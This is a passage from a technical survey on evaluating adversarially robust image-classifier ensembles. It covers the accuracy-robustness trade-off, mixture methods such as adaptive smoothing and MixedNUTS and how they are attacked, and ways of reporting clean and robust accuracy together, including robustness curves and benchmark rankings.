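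Yao and colleagues' search also has limited power to change an ensemble's combination rule, which is often the most useful thing to change. It can remove a layer only if the layer's input and output have the same dimensions, so it can't remove a rule that turns three members' scores for ten classes into a single set of ten. In CrossMax, the two subtraction steps keep the dimensions the same, so the search could remove them if the code made each a separate layer. It couldn't remove the final step, which reduces the members' scores to one per class, although replacing the whole rule helped Zhang and colleagues most.

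The search's losses also use only the ensemble's final output, so it could not have discovered an attack like MORA, which gives each member its own weight. An evaluator can get around both limits by writing a few variants of the ensemble by hand, such as one that averages logits and one that averages probabilities, and running the search on each. The evaluator then tests the resulting images on the original ensemble. An AI agent can rewrite the combination rule itself, so in principle it doesn't need handwritten variants.

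*Auto-ART*, published in April 2026 by the independent researcher Abhijit Talluri, automates a different part of the evaluation. Besides its literature review, it provides a toolkit with more than 50 attacks and two quick checks to run before them, one of which tests for masked gradients. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations this check flagged had masked gradients, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed, which matters more to an evaluator.

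The other check estimates robustness without an attack, from how well a network's internal features separate the classes. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 models agreed with AutoAttack's with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, which means the two ranked about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. Talluri notes that this measure has been tested only on convolutional networks. Each member of an ensemble has its own features, and none of them reflects the combination rule, so the measure would rate the same five members as equally robust whether they voted or averaged their logits.

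A successful attack counts whether a person, a search or a language model wrote it, because the separate checking script can confirm that the images fool the original ensemble within the budget. When an automated attack fails, the evaluator needs to know why, because an agent that never got the code running or a search that ran out of time leaves an accuracy figure that looks the same as one from a thorough attack. Developers who report an automated evaluation should therefore publish the agent's log or the search's list of attempts, along with the result of a planted-example test on the final attack.

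## What ensembles gain and lose in natural accuracy

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than networks trained only for accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture, wherever published figures existed. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. An ensemble may recover some of that loss by averaging several robust models, or by combining a robust model with an accurate one. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is avoidable.

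### A problem where no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature usually equals the label, and *d* weak features each lean very slightly towards it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

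Suppose *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature that far towards the wrong class. The average then has a mean of −0.03*y*, and the same classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is too large for a shift of 0.06 to change its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

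Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The bound holds because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Let *u* be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and *v* its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so that δ = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only if it would get that clean input wrong, which has probability *v*. Likewise,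 it gets the remaining attacked inputs right with probability *u*. Robust accuracy is therefore at most *pv* + (1 − *p*)*u*. For a given δ, this is largest when *u* is 0 and *v* is δ/(1 − *p*), which gives the bound.

More training data cannot help here, because the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues saw a related pattern on real images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy with very few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full data sets. This is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show that real images behave like their invented distribution.

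### How TRADES splits the error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{natural}}+R_{\text{boundary}} .$$

The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. The boundary error equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so a network with 84% clean and 49% robust accuracy has a natural error of 16% and a boundary error of 35%.

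This equation holds for every classifier and doesn't by itself imply a conflict between natural and robust accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues give an example where the two do conflict. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of length ε and label them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that learns the pattern perfectly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has no boundary, so its error stays at 50% under attack.

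Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error. For several classes, it minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),f(x')\big),$$

where *D* measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the other term penalises predictions that an attacker can move. Developers choose β to set the balance, and have to train a new network for each value.

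### Are the classes really that close together?

In the interval example the classes touch, so no classifier could keep a boundary away from both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in real image data. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move an image less than a third of the way to the midpoint between either pair. The classes in MNIST, SVHN and a reduced ImageNet were also far enough apart, after the researchers removed a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two.

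If any two classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than *r*. Such a perturbation leaves an image less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from all the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent in these data sets. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because their two classes overlap.

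The fact that such a classifier exists doesn't mean we can train it. The construction requires the full extent of each class, including images nobody has collected. The nearest practical equivalent, which compares a new image with stored training images, gets only about 35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes a similar point with a family of artificial problems, each of which has a perfectly robust classifier. A simple learning algorithm reaches perfect clean accuracy on every problem, but the paper argues that learning to be robust takes more data.

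The training results suggest that learning is indeed where things go wrong. An adversarially trained network in Yang and colleagues' tests withstood ten-step PGD on about 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of the test images. They then added dropout during training, a standard remedy for overfitting:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
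| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 93.81% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 40.00% |
| Adversarial training with dropout | 85.20% | 43.07% | 42.13% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 35.88% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% | 32.37% |

Dropout improved both clean and robust accuracy under TRADES, which would be impossible if the networks were already at a fundamental limit. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness. Ten-step PGD is a weak attack, so all the robust accuracies are probably too high, but the nine-point gap in clean accuracy between TRADES and ordinary training doesn't depend on the attack.

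### What extra data and newer methods have changed

Extra training images improve both natural and robust accuracy, even without labels. In robust self-training, as described in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), an ordinary classifier labels the unlabelled images, and the robust network then trains on them together with the original images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes such methods as pushing the trade-off frontier outward. The benefit of extra data supports Yang and colleagues' explanation, since no amount of data would help in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

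Better training objectives help too. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a loss that beat TRADES by 2.54 points in clean accuracy and 1.12 points in robust accuracy with a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports less consistent results from training more often on clean CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 improved from 92.08% to 92.77% on clean images and from 43.45% to 44.85% at 8/255. A WideResNet-28-10 also improved on clean images, but its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.27% to 46.63%.

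The most recent evidence comes from a different task, recognising where someone took a photograph by finding the best match in a database. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), a new training method reached 47.3% robust accuracy on one model while losing 4.6 points on clean photographs. Plain adversarial training reached only 21.7% when the loss on clean photographs was limited to ten points. It eventually reached 56.1%, but lost roughly three times as many points on clean photographs as the new method.

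So how much clean accuracy a robust model loses depends heavily on the training method, as Yang and colleagues predicted. Nobody has yet eliminated this loss at the usual CIFAR budget of ℓ∞ 8/255. In Bunzel's data, which include no robust model newer than 2024, no model tested at that budget matched the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture.

### Averaging members with the same goal

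Averaging raises clean accuracy because different members make partly different mistakes. If three networks are each right on 90% of images and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on

$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=97.2\%$$

of them. Real networks find many of the same images hard, so the gain is smaller.

An attacker looks for a perturbation that makes enough members fail on the same image, so members whose errors are independent on clean images can still fail together under attack. ADP, for example, beat a single undefended network on clean images, but its robust accuracy fell to zero under stronger attacks.

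Averaging probabilities does carry over one guarantee to attacked images. The negative logarithm is a convex function, so the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities can't exceed the average of the members' cross-entropies. This is true of every perturbed image, including the worst one for the ensemble:

$$\max_{\delta}\Big[-\log\frac1M\sum_m p_{m,y}(x+\delta)\Big]\ \le\ \frac1M\sum_m\max_{\delta}\big[-\log p_{m,y}(x+\delta)\big].$$

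The right-hand side is the average of the members' own worst-case losses. This average is very large if an attacker can make each member assign almost all its probability to a wrong label, so the guarantee is useful only when the members are already robust. Even then, it applies to the loss, not the number of correct labels.

This is a reason to build ensembles from adversarially trained members, but the gains are uneven. Deng and Mu's method in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* raised the clean accuracy of CLDL, an existing CIFAR-100 ensemble, from 58.09% to 59.63%. Accuracy at 8/255 rose by less than half a point under three attacks and fell from 15.52% to 14.36% under a fourth, so the better clean accuracy was not a sign of a stronger defence for that ensemble. The paper summarises its gains as percentages of the original accuracy, so a rise of 1.54 points appears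 as 2.7%.

### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Members of an ensemble don't all need to be robust. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine one ordinary classifier, which an attacker can fool on practically every image, with one robust classifier. If *g<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>i</sub>* are the probabilities that the ordinary and the robust model give to class *i*, the mixture gives it

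$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x).$$

It may seem reckless to give any weight to a model with no robustness. But probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the damage the ordinary model can do has a limit. Suppose that on some perturbed image the robust model prefers class *y*, and its probability for *y* exceeds its probability for every other class by at least *m*. The mixture's lead of *y* over another class *i* is

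$$(1-\alpha)\,(g_y-g_i)+\alpha\,(h_y-h_i)\ \ge\ -(1-\alpha)+\alpha m .$$

The worst the ordinary model can do is put all its probability on *i*, which makes *g<sub>y</sub>* − *g<sub>i</sub>* equal to −1. The lead still can't be negative if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) introduced this condition. The margin between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the condition is useful only if α is at least one half. If α is exactly one half, the robust model has to be completely certain to meet the condition.

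With α = 0.75, the required margin is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Suppose the robust model gives a cat picture 0.60 for cat and 0.25 for dog, a margin of 0.35, and an attacker has made the ordinary model assign probability 1 to dog. The mixture gives cat 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 and dog 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375, so it still predicts cat. If the robust model's probabilities were 0.55 and 0.30, the margin would be only 0.25. The mixture would then give cat 0.4125 and dog 0.475, and the attack would succeed.

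The condition protects whatever the robust model predicts, including its mistakes. If that model labels a clean picture of a cat as a dog with a margin above one third, the ordinary model can't correct it. So the mixture works well only if the robust model has low confidence in its wrong predictions and high confidence in its correct ones, even under attack. Bai and colleagues found that robust models tend to behave this way, while ordinary models are often extremely confident about adversarial examples. Averaging logits gives no comparable protection, because an attacker can drive the ordinary model's logits as high as the network allows.

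The margin must also hold at the worst perturbation, and a comfortable margin on the clean image isn't enough. Certification can sometimes settle this. If no class probability of the robust model can change by more than *L* per unit of perturbation, a clean margin of *m*<sub>0</sub> guarantees the mixture's prediction up to a distance of

$$\frac{m_0-(1-\alpha)/\alpha}{2L}.$$

With a clean margin of 0.8 and α = 0.75, that is 58% of the distance guaranteed for the robust model alone. Most strong robust classifiers have no useful certified value of *L*, so evaluators can usually only estimate the smallest margin with an attack.

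### Choosing the weight for each image

A fixed α is the same for clean and attacked photographs. Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that sets α for each input. In principle, this could combine the ordinary model's clean accuracy with the robust model's robust accuracy, and Bai and colleagues prove that a suitable rule exists. Their rule uses the ordinary model whenever it is right and the robust model otherwise, which requires knowing the correct answer. Like Yang and colleagues' theorem, their proof that a solution exists gives little indication of how closely training can approach it.

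They built the extra network from a detector of adversarial inputs, a kind of component that attackers had bypassed before. The danger is that an attacker persuades it to trust the ordinary model. Their evaluation therefore gave the attacker more power in stages:

1. PGD with 20 steps, using the gradients of the two classifiers but not those of the network that sets α.
2. The same attack with gradients through the whole system.
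3. AutoAttack with gradients through the whole system.
4. AutoAttack with an additional APGD loss that tries to lower α.

The fourth attack is properly adaptive, because it targets the component that distinguishes this defence from a plain average. But Bai and colleagues also trained the network on attacks of this type, and they claim robustness only to the types used in training. An attack with a different loss could be more effective. Setting a minimum value for α would limit the damage, because the margin condition would still apply at that minimum.

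### MixedNUTS

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, dropped the extra network and changed the members' confidence instead. The ordinary model contributes only its top class, with a probability of 1. The robust model's logits *h* go through a fixed formula,

$$s\cdot|v|^{p}\cdot\operatorname{sign}(v),\qquad v=\mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h)+c\big).$$

LN rescales the logits to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative values close to zero. Raising the result to a power *p* greater than 1 then shrinks small values and enlarges big ones. The aim is to widen the gap between the robust model's margins when it is right and when it is wrong.

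A search over 512 combinations of *s*, *p* and *c* picks the one that lets the ordinary model correct the most clean mistakes while, on CIFAR, 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers under attack keep the required margin. After one attack on the robust model, the search takes under ten seconds on a laptop, so developers can adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy without training anything. The ordinary model can still correct mistakes on CIFAR-10, where the chosen α of 0.999 gives it very little weight, because the required margin is then only about 0.001 and the transformation leaves enough of the robust model's wrong answers below it. The mixture made 28.5% fewer clean errors than the robust model alone.

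Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The budget is ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Data set | Ordinary member | Robust member | Adaptive smoothing | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.23% / 68.06% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | – | 81.48% / 58.50% |

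The benefit is largest on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over its robust member and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing, using the same two members, gained two points more clean accuracy but lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy. The tradeoff is much worse on CIFAR-10, where MixedNUTS gained 1.92 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.36 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing used an older robust member on CIFAR-10, so that row isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

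Bai and colleagues chose the settings using 1,000 of the images on which they also report results. This could have inflated the reported accuracy, but it doesn't seem to have, since clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR were about the same on the images not used to choose the settings.

### Attacking the mixture

MixedNUTS has a gradient-masking problem. The ordinary model contributes only its top class, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and GELU can flatten the robust model's gradient as well. Bai and colleagues therefore computed gradients on a stand-in that restores the ordinary model's full probabilities and takes 90% of the robust part from the original logits. The other 10% comes from the transformed logits, which gives the attack some information about the transformation. AutoAttack's gradient-based parts use the stand-in's gradients, but an attack counts as successful only if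 the real mixture makes an error.

On CIFAR-100, this attack reduced accuracy to 41.80%. When the stand-in used only the transformed logits, accuracy was 42.97%, and Square broke 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the bypass in place, Square broke no additional images. A second version used the real mixture for the forward pass and the stand-in only for the backward pass, much like BPDA. It was weaker on all three data sets, by at most 0.4 points.

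Both attacks came from the defence's developers and use the same stand-in, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent attacks. The margin condition is more reassuring because, although the ordinary member is easy to fool, fooling it doesn't help an attacker until the robust member's margin drops below the threshold. Most of the evaluation therefore consists of finding the smallest margin of one deterministic network, and well-tested attacks exist for that problem.

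The available figures suggest that the search for small margins was not quite thorough enough. If 98.5% of the robust member's successes kept the required margin, the mixture would have at least 70.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.0% on CIFAR-100, but the measured values were 69.71% and 41.80%. This small shortfall could come partly from choosing the settings on a sample, but Bai and colleagues also estimated the margins by attacking the robust model without its power transformation. A useful next test would minimise the transformed margin directly while pushing the ordinary model towards the runner-up class.

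### Does any ensemble win at equal cost?

MixedNUTS needs 25% more computation per prediction than its robust member on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and about twice as much on ImageNet. On CIFAR it also has nearly twice as many parameters. The ordinary member also benefits from pretraining on a large outside data set. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from that data, which a single robust network could perhaps also learn to use.

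Bai and colleagues mixed two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one trained ordinarily and one trained with TRADES at β = 6. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this mixture, called MixedNUTS, gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than single TRADES networks trained at several values of β. They also trained a larger TRADES network with the same parameter count and computation per prediction as the mixture, and it did no better than the smaller one.

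That result comes closer than any other in this literature to showing a better trade-off at equal compute under an adaptive attack. I don't think it's conclusive, because the larger network used a training schedule designed for the smaller one, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this hurt its performance. TRADES was also five years old by then, and the newer losses and training methods described above beat it with a single network.

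BARRE, the randomised ensemble described earlier, could be said to match a single network's compute for a different reason, since it runs only one member per prediction. But its developers had to train and store four or five networks. An improvement in robust accuracy alone also doesn't establish a better trade-off. A convincing test would give a single network the same data, total training compute and compute per prediction as the ensemble, tune its training properly, and have someone other than the ensemble's developers attack both.

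## Reporting clean and robust accuracy together

After attacking an ensemble and its baselines, an evaluator has a separate accuracy for each attack on each model. Even the lowest accuracy for a model can overstate its robustness, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

### Counting each input once

An input counts as lost if any valid attack fools the model on it. An attack is valid if the altered image stays within the budget and fools the complete ensemble, which a separate script can confirm. Suppose a test uses ten images and the model gets the last one wrong before anyone attacks it. A cross marks an error:

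| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| Attack C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 80% |
| Any of them | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |

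The three attacks fool the model on five different images, since A and B overlap only on image 3. Adding the image that was wrong from the start leaves four out of ten. In symbols, the minimum over attacks *a* comes before the average over images:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a}\ \mathbf 1[f(x_i+\delta_a(x_i))=y_i],$$

where "no attack" counts as one of the options. Carlini and colleagues recommend this rule partly because it prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defence does better against one attack and its rival does better against another.

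They add that taking the strongest attack for each image often gives a result close to that of the strongest single attack. For example, Zhang and colleagues had two separately developed attacks on the multi-resolution ensemble, which reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 11.3% and 13.8%. Taking the better attack for each image reduced it to 10.9%.

A model that makes random choices needs more care because each extra attack gives it another chance to misclassify an image through an unlucky draw. The evaluator should estimate expected accuracy on each attack's final image from many draws, pick the attack with the lowest estimate, and score that image again on fresh draws. Without the second scoring, the reported accuracy would be too low on average, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually low partly by chance. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the images that their randomized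 model initially got wrong, since it might classify them correctly on the next draw.

### Two numbers for every model

The ensemble and every baseline need both a clean and a robust accuracy. Suppose one model has 92% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and another has 84% and 52%. If attackers alter a share *q* of all inputs, the models' overall accuracies are

$$92(1-q)+40q \qquad\text{and}\qquad 84(1-q)+52q .$$

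The two models are equally accurate at *q* = 0.4, so the 92/40 model is right more often only if fewer than 40% of inputs are attacked. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 6%. Carlini and colleagues also argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very rare and errors under attack do little harm.

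These are the leading RobustBench entries and the two best ensembles at ℓ∞ 8/255, from copies of the leaderboards dated 2 April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and 3 April 2026 for CIFAR-100. "Best known" is the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found:

| Data set | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
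| | MixedNUTS (ensemble) | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| | Adaptive smoothing (ensemble) | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| | MixedNUTS (ensemble) | 83.08% | 41.91% | 41.80% |
| | Adaptive smoothing (ensemble) | 85.21% | 38.72% | 38.72% |

The leaders had probably not changed by the summer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, lists the same CIFAR-10 model first, and Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboards in July. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack column. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network, and an attack using BPDA lowered its accuracy by 2.18 points. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and ranks models by the best known figure.

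By the break-even calculation, MixedNUTS is right more often than the leader on CIFAR-100 unless attackers alter more than 90% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, that threshold is only about 27%.

### Pareto plots and matched comparisons

A Pareto plot puts clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other, with one point per model. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, and the best choice among them depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do.

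On both leaderboards, the frontier consists of the leading single network, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing. Ranking by robust accuracy alone puts the two ensembles sixth and eighth on CIFAR-10. But small differences can decide which models are on the frontier. Adaptive smoothing is on the CIFAR-10 frontier only because it correctly classified four more of the 10,000 clean images than MixedNUTS.

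The plot should also include an ordinary, undefended network. As Bunzel points out, a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy can't otherwise tell whether making the model robust lowered clean accuracy by two points or ten. The measured gap depends on which ordinary network the report uses. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, robust models averaged 12.0 points below the best ordinary model on record, but 7.9 points below ordinary networks of the same architecture.

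If a method has a setting that trades one accuracy for the other, such as β in TRADES, the evaluator can adjust it until the baseline and the ensemble have equal clean accuracy, then compare their robust accuracy. Otherwise, a straight line between two baselines on the plot is a useful standard. Picking one of two models with equal probability for each input gives the average of their clean accuracies and, in expectation, at least the average of their robust accuracies. For the 92/40 and 84/52 models, these averages are 88% and 46%. Neither model dominates an ensemble with 88% clean and 45% robust accuracy, but a random choice between them matches the ensemble's clean accuracy and exceeds its robust accuracy.

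Some papers combine the two accuracies into one score. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, report the mean and another combined score beside the separate figures. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) uses the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy to argue that its method has the better balance. A plain average equals overall accuracy only when attackers alter exactly half of all inputs, which few services would expect. On this average, the 84/52 model beats the 92/40 model by 68% to 66%. If a tenth of inputs were attacked, the 92/40 model would have the higher overall accuracy, 86.8% to 80.8%. An undefended network with 98.5% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy averages 49.25%, the same as a model with 60% clean and 38.5% robust accuracy. Reporting the average beside the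 two accuracies does no harm, but ranking models by it relies on an unstated assumption about how often attacks happen.

### Accuracy at every budget

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 recent conference papers on robustness and found that 12 gave results for only a single budget. They then tested small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ perturbations. These are the robust accuracies for four training methods:

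| Budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255, so a developer could make it look like the best or the worst method by choosing the budget. Curves can also reveal that a model is tuned to one budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Risse and colleagues found that the slope changed near the budget used in training, possibly because training had moved the decision boundaries just beyond it.

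Minimum-norm attacks, which like FAB look for the smallest successful perturbation, make the curve cheap to compute. One run gives a distance *d*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) for each image, with zero for images the model already gets wrong. The curve is then

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[d(x_i)>\varepsilon].$$

An attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD or MORA, needs a separate run for each budget. For an ensemble, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 are a reasonable minimum, and an image broken at one budget also counts as broken at every larger one.

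### How "Adversarial Frontiers" ranks attacks and defences

Scionis and colleagues built their July 2026 benchmark around whole curves. They used seven minimum-norm attack algorithms, including a version of Auto-PGD that they adapted to search for small perturbations, and added random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. For each image, they kept the smallest distance that any attack found, which applies the worst-case rule from the ten-image example to distances. The resulting curve, called the attack frontier, is the lowest robustness estimate that all the attacks together can produce.

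The frontier also gives a way to score attacks, which comes from *AttackBench* (2024). That benchmark was a response to papers that each reported beating earlier attacks, but with different settings and numbers of passes through the model. It gives every attack the same maximum number of passes and measures how close its curve comes to the frontier. Let *C* be the model's clean accuracy and ε<sub>0</sub> the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If *S<sub>a</sub>* is the area under attack *a*'s curve up to ε<sub>0</sub> and *S*<sub>*</sub> is the area under the frontier, the attack's optimality is

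$$\frac{C\varepsilon_0-S_a}{C\varepsilon_0-S_*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, even if smaller perturbations exist.

Running the whole pool on every new model would take too much compute, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller sets of attacks. They do this much as AutoAE does, but judge each addition by how much it improves average optimality per extra forward or backward pass. They call each pass a query and offer budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 and continue only if the result is unclear. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, more passes with these attacks can't put the new model ahead. A different attack still could, by lowering the established model's curve.

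They chose the sets using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. Besides the good ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results described earlier, the sets with 12,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 models under ℓ1. But at the single budgets that RobustBench uses for ℓ∞, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack is therefore still a sensible choice for the standard ℓ∞ figure, and minimum-norm attacks can supply the rest of the curve.

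Rankings changed a lot with the budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places across the budgets tested. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places. The mix of models probably explains part of the ℓ2 result, because only five of the 20 were trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Rankings were steadier above the standard ℓ∞ budgets, where Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models change order, on ImageNet.

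To rank defences without choosing a budget, they propose the Defense Optimality Index. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the defence frontier, an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model in the pool. The area under a robustness curve is just the average distance over all images, so for model *f* the index comes to

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_g d_g(x_i)},$$

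where *g* runs over all the models in the pool. Here is a made-up case with two models and three images, with distances in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 82% |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 68% |
| Defence frontier | 4 | 6 | 12 | 7.3 | 100% |

Model A has the higher index because of its large distance on image 3. But it gets image 1 wrong without any attack, and at a budget of 3/255 it classifies two images correctly while model B classifies all three correctly. The index doesn't show at which budgets a model is strong, and clean accuracy has little influence on it. Among real CIFAR-10 models, one ranked first under ℓ∞ with an index of 87.7%, ahead of two models at 83.8% and 83.7%, although both had slightly higher robust accuracy at 8/255.

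A model's index can also change when someone adds a better defence or a stronger attack to the pool. It is a poor guide to robustness under other norms, since the model that came first under ℓ∞ was 16th of 20 under ℓ2. The most serious limitation for ensembles is that all the attacks use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients, so an ensemble that obfuscates them could get a misleadingly high index. An evaluator should add the results of the adaptive and black-box attacks to the curve before computing any area.

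### Sample size, training seeds and compute

A robust accuracy *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen images has a 95% interval of roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

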